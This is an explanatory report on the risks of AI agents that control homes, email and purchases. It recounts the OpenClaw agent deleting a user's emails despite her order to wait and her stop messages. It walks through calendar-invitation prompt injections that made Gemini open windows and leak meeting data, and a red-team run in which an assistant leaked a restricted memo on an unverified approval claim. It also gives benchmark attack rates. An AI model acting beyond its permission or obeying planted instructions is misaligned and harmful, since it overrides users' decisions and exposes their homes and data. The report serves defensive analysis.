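The instruction clearly helped, but many failures remained. Even with it, the safest model, Gemma 4 26B, mishandled about 10 percent of harmful requests when they came first and about 5 percent when they came after 20 ordinary tasks. A server that rejects every command to disable a carbon monoxide detector would block all such attempts made through it.

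The difference between the columns may matter a lot in a home, where people often ask for one thing and walk away. If each spoken command starts a fresh session, the agent is always in the weaker position. Sun and colleagues recommend that an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it gets a risky one. An always-on agent with a long history may already have that benefit.

These rates don't predict how Claude or Gemini would behave as home agents, because the seven models are smaller and the harmful requests came from the user rather than from a misunderstanding or an attacker's email. But harmful users are a real problem in homes, where someone who controls the household's account can use it against a partner, tenant or guest. An agent that does whatever its user asks would make this easier. Withholding a tool from the agent also protects these people, provided the person who wants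 to misuse it can't turn it back on.

Training a model to be more cautious can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples that included refusals of harmful requests, it became much safer, but its accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64 to 17 percent. It had largely stopped calling tools. Removing only an agent's unlock tool, by contrast, does not affect its ability to turn on the lights.

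### What a blocked tool leaves open

In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) withheld some tools from an agent on a working Home Assistant installation. They wrote the agent's tools themselves, excluded the interfaces that manage the operating system and network, and gave the agent a temporary access token that an authorized user could revoke at any time. When they asked for information from the excluded interfaces, the agent tried to find it with the tools it still had but couldn't get it.

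The number of attempts isn't reported, so this demonstration doesn't establish a success rate. The search for another route is still worrying, because many homes have one. Google's block on unlocking covers calls through Google's server, but an agent may be able to open the same door through the lock maker's own connector, if there is one, or through a browser logged in to the maker's website. A garage door can have the same problem if a platform groups it with window blinds instead of locks. An agent that can speak through the hallway speaker could also ask a child to open the front door.

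An owner therefore has to check every way an agent could trigger an action. Removing the lock from Home Assistant's exposed entities does little good if an exposed script named "Welcome home" still unlocks the front door.

Heating poses a different problem, because an agent that manages it needs to be able to change it. An agent that can turn the heating down overnight to save money can also turn it off in January while the family is away, which could freeze the pipes, or make a baby's bedroom dangerously hot. Exposing the thermostat to the agent is a yes-or-no choice, so something else has to enforce a minimum and maximum temperature. Preferably the thermostat itself would do this, since it would also block a bad command from a phone app.

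Alarms call for the opposite rule to heating. A household benefits when an agent reads a smoke or carbon monoxide detector and sends a warning, but has little reason to let the agent silence one. If burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm, somebody is usually in the kitchen to press the button. An owner might let the agent arm a burglar alarm but not disarm it. Even arming can go wrong if a guest is asleep in the living room, although a false alarm is usually much less serious than a burglary.

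An agent with access to cameras and event logs can cause harm even if it never operates a device. Suppose the hall motion sensor stops detecting movement at 8:15 every weekday, the lights stay off and the washing machine runs only in the evening. None of these facts is very sensitive alone, but together they reveal when the house is empty. An agent can easily combine them through Google's Home MCP, which is partly intended for answering questions about past events.

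Access to the event log is most dangerous when the agent can also send what it reads to other people. An agent without email access can mislead its owner about the house, but it can't email the family's timetable to a burglar. With email access, it can do both, and an attacker could plant instructions to do so in an incoming email. The owner may have granted the two permissions months apart and never considered them together.

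Home Assistant's read-only option stops the agent from changing anything, but an agent with the administrator set can still read every log and history. Giving the agent only device control is more private, because it then sees only the current state of the exposed entities. But an always-on agent that checks the lights every ten minutes can build its own history within a week.

Cameras also record people from outside the household. Claude connects to Home Assistant from the cloud, so whatever it reads about the home leaves the house. A parent who asks for clips of the children may be comfortable with that, but the children's friends and their parents haven't agreed to it. Leaving the indoor cameras off the list of exposed entities is a simple precaution, and the agent can still control the lights and heating without them.

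### How accurately agents use what they have

Withholding dangerous tools is more useful if the agent handles the remaining ones well. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested how well six models do this, using HomeBench, a published collection of 175,000 smart-home test cases. They chose its hardest category, in which one request involves several devices and mixes valid and invalid instructions. The best model in the original HomeBench tests had succeeded on only 38 percent of these cases.

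They used 441 of the 4,414 cases in this category for training and sampled 250 for testing. They tried each model in four ways. The base version answered in a single attempt with no changes. The optimized version also had one attempt, but software had used the training cases to improve its prompt. ReAct ran the model in a loop much like a personal agent's. Reflexion added a second model call that looked for repeated errors and had the agent write itself a revised plan.

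The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of issued commands that were correct with the share of required commands that the agent issued. If a request needs four commands and the agent issues those four plus one extra, it scores 89 percent. The score is the same whether the extra command turns on a lamp or unlocks a door.

| F1 score, to the nearest percent | Base | Optimized | ReAct | Reflexion |
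|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 variant | 86 | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87 | 89 | 85 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86 | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 85 | 78 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46 | 52 | 45 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 | 38 | 28 | 29 |

The loops made five of the six models slightly worse. Most of these drops are well within the study's margin of error of about six points, so it is safer to conclude only that looping didn't help. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the agent has little left to discover when the prompt already lists the devices and tools. The choice of model mattered much more, and an owner who runs a small model at home for privacy may get more wrong commands.

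Even the best score, about 90 percent, is too low for a household to ignore the agent's mistakes. If the agent switches the wrong lamps, the family will be annoyed. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the study can't show by how much.

The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate 50 cases about things going wrong in a home, such as power failures, lost network connections and threats to life, and checked them by hand. Each reported score is based on 25 of these cases. Every model did poorly, with F1 scores between 33 and 49 percent.

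Averaged over the six models, agent loops did about as well as single attempts on these failures. The base versions scored 43.4 percent, ReAct 43.5 and Reflexion 42.3. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that the loops did better and recommend using them for this purpose, but these scores give little support for that. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the individual scores extend five to ten points in each direction, so the loops could have a real advantage that 25 cases are too few to detect.

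The live installation contained dummy devices and some real ones, such as a smart light. The researchers left out critical devices to reduce the risk, so the live trial didn't show how an agent would handle a lock, a boiler or an alarm in an occupied house.

The study also shows why someone might want to give an agent more than Device control. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected Home Assistant's narrower interface because it excluded all administrative tasks, and an agent needs administrative access to restart a failed integration. But their agents scored lowest on failure recovery. An owner whose hallway sensor has stopped responding could instead connect the agent to the administrator set in read-only mode, ask it to find the fault in the logs, and then make the repair themselves.

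## OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted email that its user had told it not to touch without her approval. The user was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. Her X post about the incident had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

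### From the toy inbox to the real one

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She tested it for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and it did well, so she moved on to her real email. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail in some other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

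The agent began deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows it running shell commands on a Gmail account. One command, labelled a "nuclear option" in a comment, was meant to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's keep list. Another comment contains an instruction to keep looping until everything old is gone.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, and the commands kept coming. She then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed every process on it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when she confronted the agent afterwards, it admitted breaking her instruction and apologized.

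Reports disagree about how much mail she lost. Dataconomy reports over 200 emails, IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands, and Gizmodo reports the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The most common figure, hundreds, appears in the agent's own apology, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That is probably the best figure available, but it combines trashed and archived messages and comes from the agent's account of its actions rather than a log. "The entire inbox" is harder to believe, because the command in the screenshot excluded recent mail and the keep list. The screenshot also doesn't show how much of that command had finished when Yue reached the computer.

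Nearly everything known about the case comes from Yue. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, a page on an unofficial OpenClaw site, notes that no session logs or developer post-mortem are public. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it happened. That seems unlikely, since a safety director gains little by inventing a story about making what she called a "rookie mistake".

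### How compaction can remove a rule

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every email the agent opens uses some of it. OpenClaw (2026) already had automatic compaction on by default in mid-February.

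OpenClaw's *Compaction*, from the current documentation, describes how the process works now:

1. The harness tracks how full the window is. With a window of one million tokens, it usually starts compacting at 750,000.
2. It sends the older part of the conversation to a model to summarize, up to a limit of about 40,000 tokens. If the history is longer, half of that allowance goes to the newest of these messages and a quarter to the user's older ones. The rest goes to the very oldest messages and samples from the middle.
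3. The model writes a summary, by default no longer than 16,000 characters.
4. The harness puts the summary in place of the older messages, keeps the most recent ones word for word, and lets the agent carry on. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

In a very long session, the summarizing model may therefore receive only about a twentieth of the text it is summarizing. The version Yue ran may have differed in detail, but it also replaced old messages with a summary. The table gives an invented example of what can happen to an instruction like hers.

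| | Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Check this inbox too and suggest what to delete. Don't act until I tell you." | "The user wants old mail cleared from several accounts, including this one." |
| Work so far | Hundreds of emails and search results | "Archived two accounts. Keep list has 40 messages." |
| Tools | Run shell commands | Run shell commands |
| Mailbox access | Full | Full |

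Everything in this summary is true, but it leaves out the condition. The agent keeps its tools and mailbox access because they were never part of the conversation. The harness supplies the list of tools each time it calls the model, and the login token is stored on the computer. Yue's request may have been especially easy to shorten this way because it was an exception within a larger job that did involve archiving mail.

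Compaction also exists outside OpenClaw. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes the same feature in the institute's own framework for testing agents.

Yue's diagnosis doesn't explain all of the agent's behavior. Before the incident, she had gone through its instruction files and deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find. She said afterwards that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out. A leftover instruction would fit her explanation, since an instruction in a file can outlast one given in chat.

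Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her stop messages, since it keeps the newest text in the conversation. The messages may not have reached the model in time. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* says that the harness now passes a message sent during a run to the model at its next step, but users can set it to hold messages until the run ends. A shell loop that was already running could also have kept deleting emails without calling the model. Or the model may have read her messages and continued anyway, and only the logs could show which of these happened.

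### Why weeks of testing missed it

Unlike the real inbox, the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each email takes up 500 tokens and the harness compacts at 150,000 tokens. A test inbox of 50 emails would use only 25,000 tokens. However often Yue repeated that test, she would not have learned what compaction does to her instruction.

An inbox of 5,000 emails triggers 20 compactions, the first after 300 emails and the rest at intervals of 240. If the instruction has a 95 percent chance of surviving each one, it has about a 36 percent chance of surviving all 20 (0.95 to the twentieth power). The real odds would differ, because a rule that gets into one summary is likely to be copied into the next. But the agent can follow the instruction for the first 300 emails and then start deleting, so even watching the start of the real job would not have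 been enough.

A better test would have triggered compaction, which never happened with the small inbox. OpenClaw users can trigger it manually by typing `/compact`, so Yue could have given the instruction, compacted the conversation a few times and checked whether the agent still waited. She could also have filled the toy inbox with several thousand worthless emails. Either test might have exposed this failure before it affected mail she cared about, though neither would have proved the agent safe.

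### A rule the model cannot forget

After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to its memory: show the plan, get approval, then act. This is better than leaving the rule in the chat because, as OpenClaw's *Memory* (January 2026) explains, the model only "remembers" what gets written to disk. But the long-term memory file loads only in the user's main private session, so a rule saved there wouldn't apply when the agent works in a group chat. Even when the rule is loaded, the model can still break it.

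OpenClaw has since changed compaction to keep a copy of the user's active request in the summary, even after repeated compactions, and to add a separate record quoting the user's recent messages. These changes would have made Yue's instruction more likely to survive. According to the documentation, the fallback for difficult cases is still "deliberately lossy", and older details and pending requests can disappear. Users get a warning when a summary is degraded in this way, but they aren't told about routine compaction unless they turn on notifications.

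The stronger remedy is for the harness to enforce the rule by refusing any deletion Yue hasn't approved, even if the model has forgotten the rule. OpenClaw had a version of this before the incident. Its *Exec Approvals* (2026), dated 19 February, describes a guardrail that allows a shell command only if it complies with the policy, is on a list of permitted commands and, optionally, has the user's approval. Whether Yue had it switched on is not public.

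A later copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a file on the host computer in which the owner can write `ask: "always"`. The harness then prompts the owner to approve every command, even if the session's settings call for fewer prompts. With this setting, Yue could have stopped the deletions by refusing the first command, but she would also have had to approve every harmless search of the inbox. If she had avoided those prompts by approving the whole mail program, she would have approved its trash command too.

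Since release 2026.3.28, about a month after the incident, plugins have been able to pause any tool call and ask the user first (Hex, 2026, *OpenClaw 2026.3.28*). A plugin could let searches through and ask only about deletions. According to the documentation, OpenClaw blocks the call if the user refuses, doesn't answer in time or can't be reached. If the owner were asleep, the job would be left unfinished and the emails would stay in the inbox, which is better than deleting them without approval.

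The owner has to set up this gate, and mistakes are easy to miss. A tutorial from Panaversity warns that a badly built plugin can load without an error and then do nothing, so it is worth testing the gate on an email nobody needs. The gate may also miss deletions inside shell commands, because an agent can write the same action in many ways or put it in a script. A separate mail tool, with "search" and "trash" as different actions, would be much easier to control.

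### Smaller and slower mistakes

Yue asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need permission to delete anything. Gmail offers programs read-only access, which would have been enough for the agent to read the whole inbox and list its suggestions. After approving the list, Yue could have given the agent more access or deleted the emails herself.

If the agent does need to tidy the inbox, its connector can let it archive or trash mail but not permanently delete it. Archived mail leaves the inbox but stays in the account. Gmail keeps trashed mail for 30 days, which gives the owner time to notice a mistake. The commands in Yue's screenshot moved mail to the trash, so this limit might not have changed what happened that evening, but it would have prevented the agent from permanently deleting anything.

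Restoring hundreds of messages is still tedious if they are mixed with others that the owner deleted on purpose. The connector could label everything the agent moves, so the owner could select the whole batch and restore it.

A cap on actions per minute would have given Yue more time. Suppose she took five minutes to notice the deletions, try to stop them and reach the computer. With a cap of ten emails a minute, she would have lost 50 emails instead of hundreds. The cap has to count emails rather than tool calls, because one shell command can trash an entire inbox. A legitimate cleanup of 5,000 emails would take a little over eight hours at that rate, which is fine for a job that runs overnight.

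But a speed limit depends on someone watching. An agent that trashes ten emails a minute will trash 4,800 while its owner sleeps for eight hours. An unsupervised agent also needs a limit on the total, such as 50 emails before it must stop and wait for its owner. OpenClaw's hook for blocking tool calls would be a natural place to enforce both limits.

### A stop that works from the phone

Yue could have stopped the agent from her phone, but only by sending an exact stop phrase. The harness checked each incoming message against a short list and ended the run if the whole message matched, without any decision by the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that the list had contained only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", apart from the command `/stop`. "STOP OPENCLAW" did not work because of the extra word,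 though "STOP" alone would have.

Release 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw, which came out within days of Yue's post, widened the list.

| Yue's message | Ended a run before the change | Ends a run now |
|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

Strict matching prevents a message like "stop by the pharmacy tomorrow" from cancelling the agent's work. But it also requires a frightened person to guess a phrase that works. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the current list, and "wait" used to work but is no longer on it. A large stop button in the chat would be better. OpenClaw's web interface has one, but that is little help to someone using WhatsApp.

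Ending the agent's run may not stop programs it left running in the background. According to the documentation, users should ask the agent to kill those programs, which means relying on the model again to stop them. An owner who can't reach the computer can also revoke the agent's access to Gmail through their Google account on the phone. Any program still running on the Mac mini would then lose its permission to access the mail.

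## The calendar invitation that operated a house

Besides losing an instruction from its user, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did, an agent can pick up one that its user never gave. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini open the windows in an apartment, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights.

The three researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, attacked only their own Google accounts and devices. They tested Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker first sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini an ordinary question about upcoming events, Gemini reads the title along with the rest of the calendar and, during the same conversation, operates the device the attacker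 chose.

The attacker needs to know the victim's email address. Whether the victim has to accept the invitation depends on their settings, because Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The known-sender setting keeps out strangers but not a colleague or a former friend.

Emails and shared documents could also carry the instructions, and the researchers reached more than home devices. They deleted calendar events, streamed video of the user through Zoom, found a phone's approximate location, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The study lists 14 outcomes. It takes one of them, disinformation planted in Gemini's memory, from an earlier blog post, and describes another, a worm that spreads by email, as something an attacker could build.

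### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk ratings from a security standard for cars. Each rating combines how much harm an attack would do with how easy it is to carry out. The last column gives their estimate of the risk with their proposed defenses in place.

| Outcome | Risk | With the proposed defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, email worm | Critical | Medium |
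| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file to the phone | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The researchers report that 73 percent of the threats rate high or worse, but only ten of the 14 threats they list do, which is 71 percent.

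The harm score is the worst of four scores, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Opening the windows rates as critical because someone could photograph the person inside. The risk of a burglar climbing in rates as severe, one level lower. All three home attacks rate as minor for daily operations because the user can easily reverse them.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and the victim's involvement. An attacker needs only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, an email address and less than a day's work, so most of the attacks average about 2.5, which counts as "very likely". This rating measures how easy an attack is. It doesn't predict whether one will happen, because none of the six scores measures how many people want to carry one out.

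### Google's response

The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a short statement from June, Google listed three additions: more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google said it had tested these defenses extensively and deployed them to all users before the study came out. It gave no success rates in the statement and called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

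The last column of the table assumes five defenses that the researchers chose, including stricter separation between Gemini's parts and a confirmation whenever an action depends on outside data. It doesn't measure Google's fixes. The researchers judged that with these defenses an attacker would need far more expertise, equipment and time, which lowers the likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit of the "unlikely" band. The defenses probably help a lot, but the medium ratings are sensitive to these estimates. If preparing the attack took just under a month instead of several months, the score would rise to 1.33 and all six medium risks would become high.

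### Why a calendar entry could open a window

In Gemini, a central model planned the work and could call several specialized agents, such as one for the calendar and one for Google Home. Google had already partly separated these agents, which couldn't call each other and didn't share their working text.

But the calendar agent had to return the event titles, because the user had asked for them. The titles entered the central model's prompt in the same stream of text as the user's own words. The stranger, who had no access to the house, had therefore put text in the prompt of a model that could call the home agent.

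The attack needed Gemini to have permission both to read the calendar and to operate the house. Without control of the house, Gemini could not have opened the windows, and if it had read nothing from outside, the stranger would have had no way to reach it. A ban on unlocking doors, like the one in Google's newer Home MCP server, would not have stopped Gemini from opening the windows.

### Why this isn't a misunderstanding

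Gemini understood what its user was asking in these attacks. A question about the week's events has an obvious meaning, and Gemini could answer it correctly and still open the window. Asking the user to clarify the question wouldn't have helped, nor would knowing more about the household. Asking the user to confirm the action could have worked, because the user would know they hadn't asked for an open window.

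Most accidental mistakes, such as texting the wrong Sam, do little damage. But an attacker tries to cause a harmful action and can reuse any text that works. An agent that gets 99.9 percent of ordinary errands right could still follow a large share of planted instructions.

OpenAI tests for unintended actions and planted instructions separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation that places the model in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. With OpenAI's default confirmation policy, Astra produced an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or message, in 3.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In an internal test of planted instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks. The tests are too different to compare those numbers directly, but a model that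 resisted every planted instruction would still sometimes make mistakes, such as buying the wrong thing, when acting for its own user.

### What current models resist

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark hides instructions in material that an agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer. The figures below are the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. The first column comes from Anthropic's results for Opus 5, as quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

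| Model | Anthropic's results | OpenAI's results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The two columns come from different versions of the test, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20 percent in one and 27 percent in the other. OpenAI's version contains 1,810 attacks, while TechFeed puts Anthropic's at 1,130. The scores therefore don't show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Opus 5 fails a tenth as often as Sol, and Astra about a third as often. This suggests that Anthropic is ahead, although a change in the mix of attacks may not affect every model equally.

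Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reports. But it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, and it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. An agent can therefore be good at resisting prompt injection and still be too willing to help a harmful user. Anthropic has since released two newer models, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

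Resistance also depends heavily on what the agent is operating. VentureBeat reported on February tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The graphical interface test is closer to the work of Muse and dots, since both use a browser.

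Anthropic has made a lot of progress there since February. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The article also mentions that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

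A model's score may also not reflect how a product built on it behaves. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents, each with ten different sets of standing instructions, on 2,000 synthetic emails. Half were ordinary phishing messages meant to fool people. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, let through under 1 percent of the phishing emails when its instructions emphasized security and 97 percent when they emphasized efficiency. Phishing isn't prompt injection, and newer models may vary less. Still, the makers of personal agents want them to seem quick and helpful, and instructions written to achieve this could make them less careful.

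### What GreyZone adds

Almost no equivalent tests exist for the household. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) could fill part of the gap. It uses 46 attack scenarios to test ten open-source agent applications written by other developers, including an email assistant, a banking assistant and a home agent. Each scenario specifies what the agent must protect and what the attacker may do. Separate software then checks the application's records to see whether the attack worked, because an agent can claim in its reply to have done something that it hasn't.

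Zhou and colleagues designed GreyZone to grade automated red-teaming services, programs that attack an agent to find its weaknesses. When such a program finds nothing, a developer who relies on it needs to know whether the agent is strong or the program is weak.

Six of the scenarios take place in a smart home. In four, the attacker tries to extract the state of the home's devices. In another, the attacker tries to obtain the code that disarms the alarm, and in the sixth, to get a door unlocked without approval. The instructions in the door scenario arrive through a camera feed, so filtering email and calendar invitations would not stop them.

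The results so far cover only two trial runs, neither in the home. In one, a coding agent received ten messages from an attacker and never revealed the login key it was protecting. In the other, an attacker asked a workplace assistant for a memo that only managers were allowed to see. The assistant refused at first. In the fourth message, the attacker claimed that a project lead had approved the request, and the assistant accepted the claim without checking. After the fifth, the assistant fetched the memo's figures from another agent and posted them in a group chat.

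Two runs can't establish a success rate, and both agents ran on GLM models rather than on Claude, GPT or Gemini. The attacker also wrote to the agents directly, instead of hiding text in something they would read later. Still, something like the second run could happen at home if a child told a smart speaker that Mum said it could open the back door. An agent that can't check such a claim should not treat it as approval.

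### When the attacker can try again

Only 0.2 percent of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying different texts because sending an email costs almost nothing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that show how the chance of a successful attack rises with repeated attempts. The last column shows what that chance would be if every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance of success.

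| Attempts | Measured success, Opus 4.5 | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than they would have if each attempt were independent. Some scenarios are probably hard to break no matter how often someone tries, while others fail early. Opus 5 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its 0.2 percent attack success rate for a single attempt would grow to about 3 percent over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate is 2.0 percent.

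The benchmark stops at 15 attempts, but a determined attacker could keep going. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, someone sending one email a day would have about a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once within a year. If Opus 5 behaves like its predecessor, the real chance is probably well below that, but the published figures don't show how far below.

Attackers can open their own account with the same assistant, try texts on it until one works, and send the victim only that one. The victim would see one strange invitation instead of several hundred, and might not notice it. The average success rate over a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often a pretested text will work.

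Defenders also have some advantages. The company that runs the assistant can update it at any time, which may stop an attack text that worked yesterday from working today. Text sent to thousands of inboxes is easier to detect and block than a message to one person.

If an attacker sends the same text to a million agents and 0.2 percent follow its instructions, the attacker controls 2,000 of them. A thief could make money from 2,000 mailboxes, but a burglar could reach few of 2,000 open windows scattered across a country. Large-scale attacks are therefore more likely to target email and payments than heating or windows. Control of the house itself is more useful to an attacker who knows the person living there.

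### How likely is an attack on a household?

Such attacks on households seem to be rare. Nassi and colleagues, who want companies to take the threat more seriously, acknowledge that few attacks of this kind have occurred outside research. They carried out their attacks on their own accounts, and GreyZone runs on local test installations.

Criminals might not bother to attack AI agents, because they have easier methods. A burglar can break in through a window without using Gemini. Litvak cites studies in which roughly 9 to 20 percent of people fell for simulated phishing. A thief who can fool one person in ten has little reason to spend weeks on a model that follows one planted instruction in 500.

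This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Nassi and colleagues were writing in 2025, before Muse, dots and Google's Home MCP server gave more agents access to mailboxes and homes. Victims may also not realize what happened. If the boiler comes on while everyone is out, most people will blame the timer rather than search their calendar for a strange invitation.

Suppose a household's agent reads one planted message a month and obeys 0.2 percent of such messages. The chance of a successful attack is then about 2.4 percent a year. If the agent also takes five irreversible actions a day and gets 99.9 percent of them right, it makes nearly two irreversible mistakes a year without any attacker. On these invented but fairly generous assumptions, the agent's own mistakes are about 75 times as frequent as successful attacks. A successful attack would usually do more harm than a text sent to the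 wrong person, but for most households the ordinary mistakes are the more pressing problem.

The risk is greater for someone who is being targeted by a person they know. A hostile former partner, for example, knows their email address, may count as a known sender, and might try an attack every day for months. Anyone in that position has good reason not to let an agent that reads their email or calendar control their home devices, even if they then have to switch on the lights by hand.

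## Meta's Muse and the keyboard sale

In the calendar attacks, the model that read a stranger's text could also control the home's devices. When the model in Meta's Muse tries to send or buy something, a separate program called Sentinel allows or blocks the action. But Sentinel relies on the permissions the user has granted, and users can grant more than they realize. In late September 2026, less than three weeks after its launch, Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger who wanted to buy a keyboard.

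### How an email leaves Muse

According to Meta (2026), each Muse user gets a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. It holds the agent, the user's data and the login details for any connected services, and no other user's agent can reach it.

Meta also separates the parts inside the machine. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, said in a blog post that the harness "runs in its own isolated cell" and doesn't see real credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, even one the user types into Muse's browser. For purchases, the payment service Link generates a card number that works only once. An attacker who hijacks the model therefore shouldn't be able to make it reveal a stored password or the user's real card number, but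 may still be able to misuse accounts that Muse can log in to.

Sentinel runs on the same machine, but Meta keeps it apart from Muse at the system level. Nothing Muse does can reach the internet without Sentinel's approval. Suppose a user asks Muse to email Sam Adeyemi, the colleague in the earlier example, about being late. Meta's descriptions suggest the following steps:

1. The user has already connected a mailbox and chosen whether Muse can only read mail or also send it.
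2. The model finds Sam's address and writes a tool call with the recipient, the subject and the text.
3. Sentinel checks the call against the user's permissions. It can allow the email, block it or ask the user.
4. If no permission covers the email, Sentinel sends the user a notification asking for approval.
5. Once the user approves, other software on the machine uses the stored login to send the email.
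6. The email appears in an audit trail, a list of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

If the user has given Muse only read access, the email should not get past step 3. If the user has given it standing permission to send mail, Sentinel skips the notification and the email goes out at once, so nobody would notice that the model had picked the wrong Sam.

### Who writes the approval request

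An approval request protects the user better if it comes from Sentinel than if the model writes it in the chat. Suppose an attacker posing as a travel agent emails the user and hides an instruction in the email for Muse to send back a scan of the user's passport. The model has read that instruction, so the attacker can influence how the model describes its next action. The table compares two invented requests for the same outgoing email.

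| | The model writes the request | Separate software builds it from the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| The user reads | "Shall I confirm your booking with the travel agent?" | "Send passport.pdf to bookings@fastfares.example?" |
| The answer goes to | The model | The software that is holding the email |
| If the model never asks | The email goes out | The email stays where it is |

Summer Yue's instruction to wait failed in the way the last row describes, because apparently nothing outside the model enforced it.

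An approval request from separate software can still fail to stop an attack, because the attacker can use an address that looks right and a user in a hurry may approve it. Text that misleads Muse might also mislead Sentinel. Meta calls Sentinel an "agent", which suggests that a language model may make some of its decisions. A fixed rule, such as always asking the user before an attachment goes to a new address, doesn't have this weakness.

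Meta doesn't want Muse to ask for approval of everything, because people who get too many requests may approve them without reading. Axios reports that Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorized them before. This is convenient, but the user no longer sees what Muse is about to send.

### What users still have to take on trust

Sentinel limits what Muse can do to the outside world, but it doesn't prevent Meta from looking inside a user's virtual machine. Meta's policies forbid this, but David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at the lab, told Wired that the company technically could, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta can also use people's queries to its models unless they opt out.

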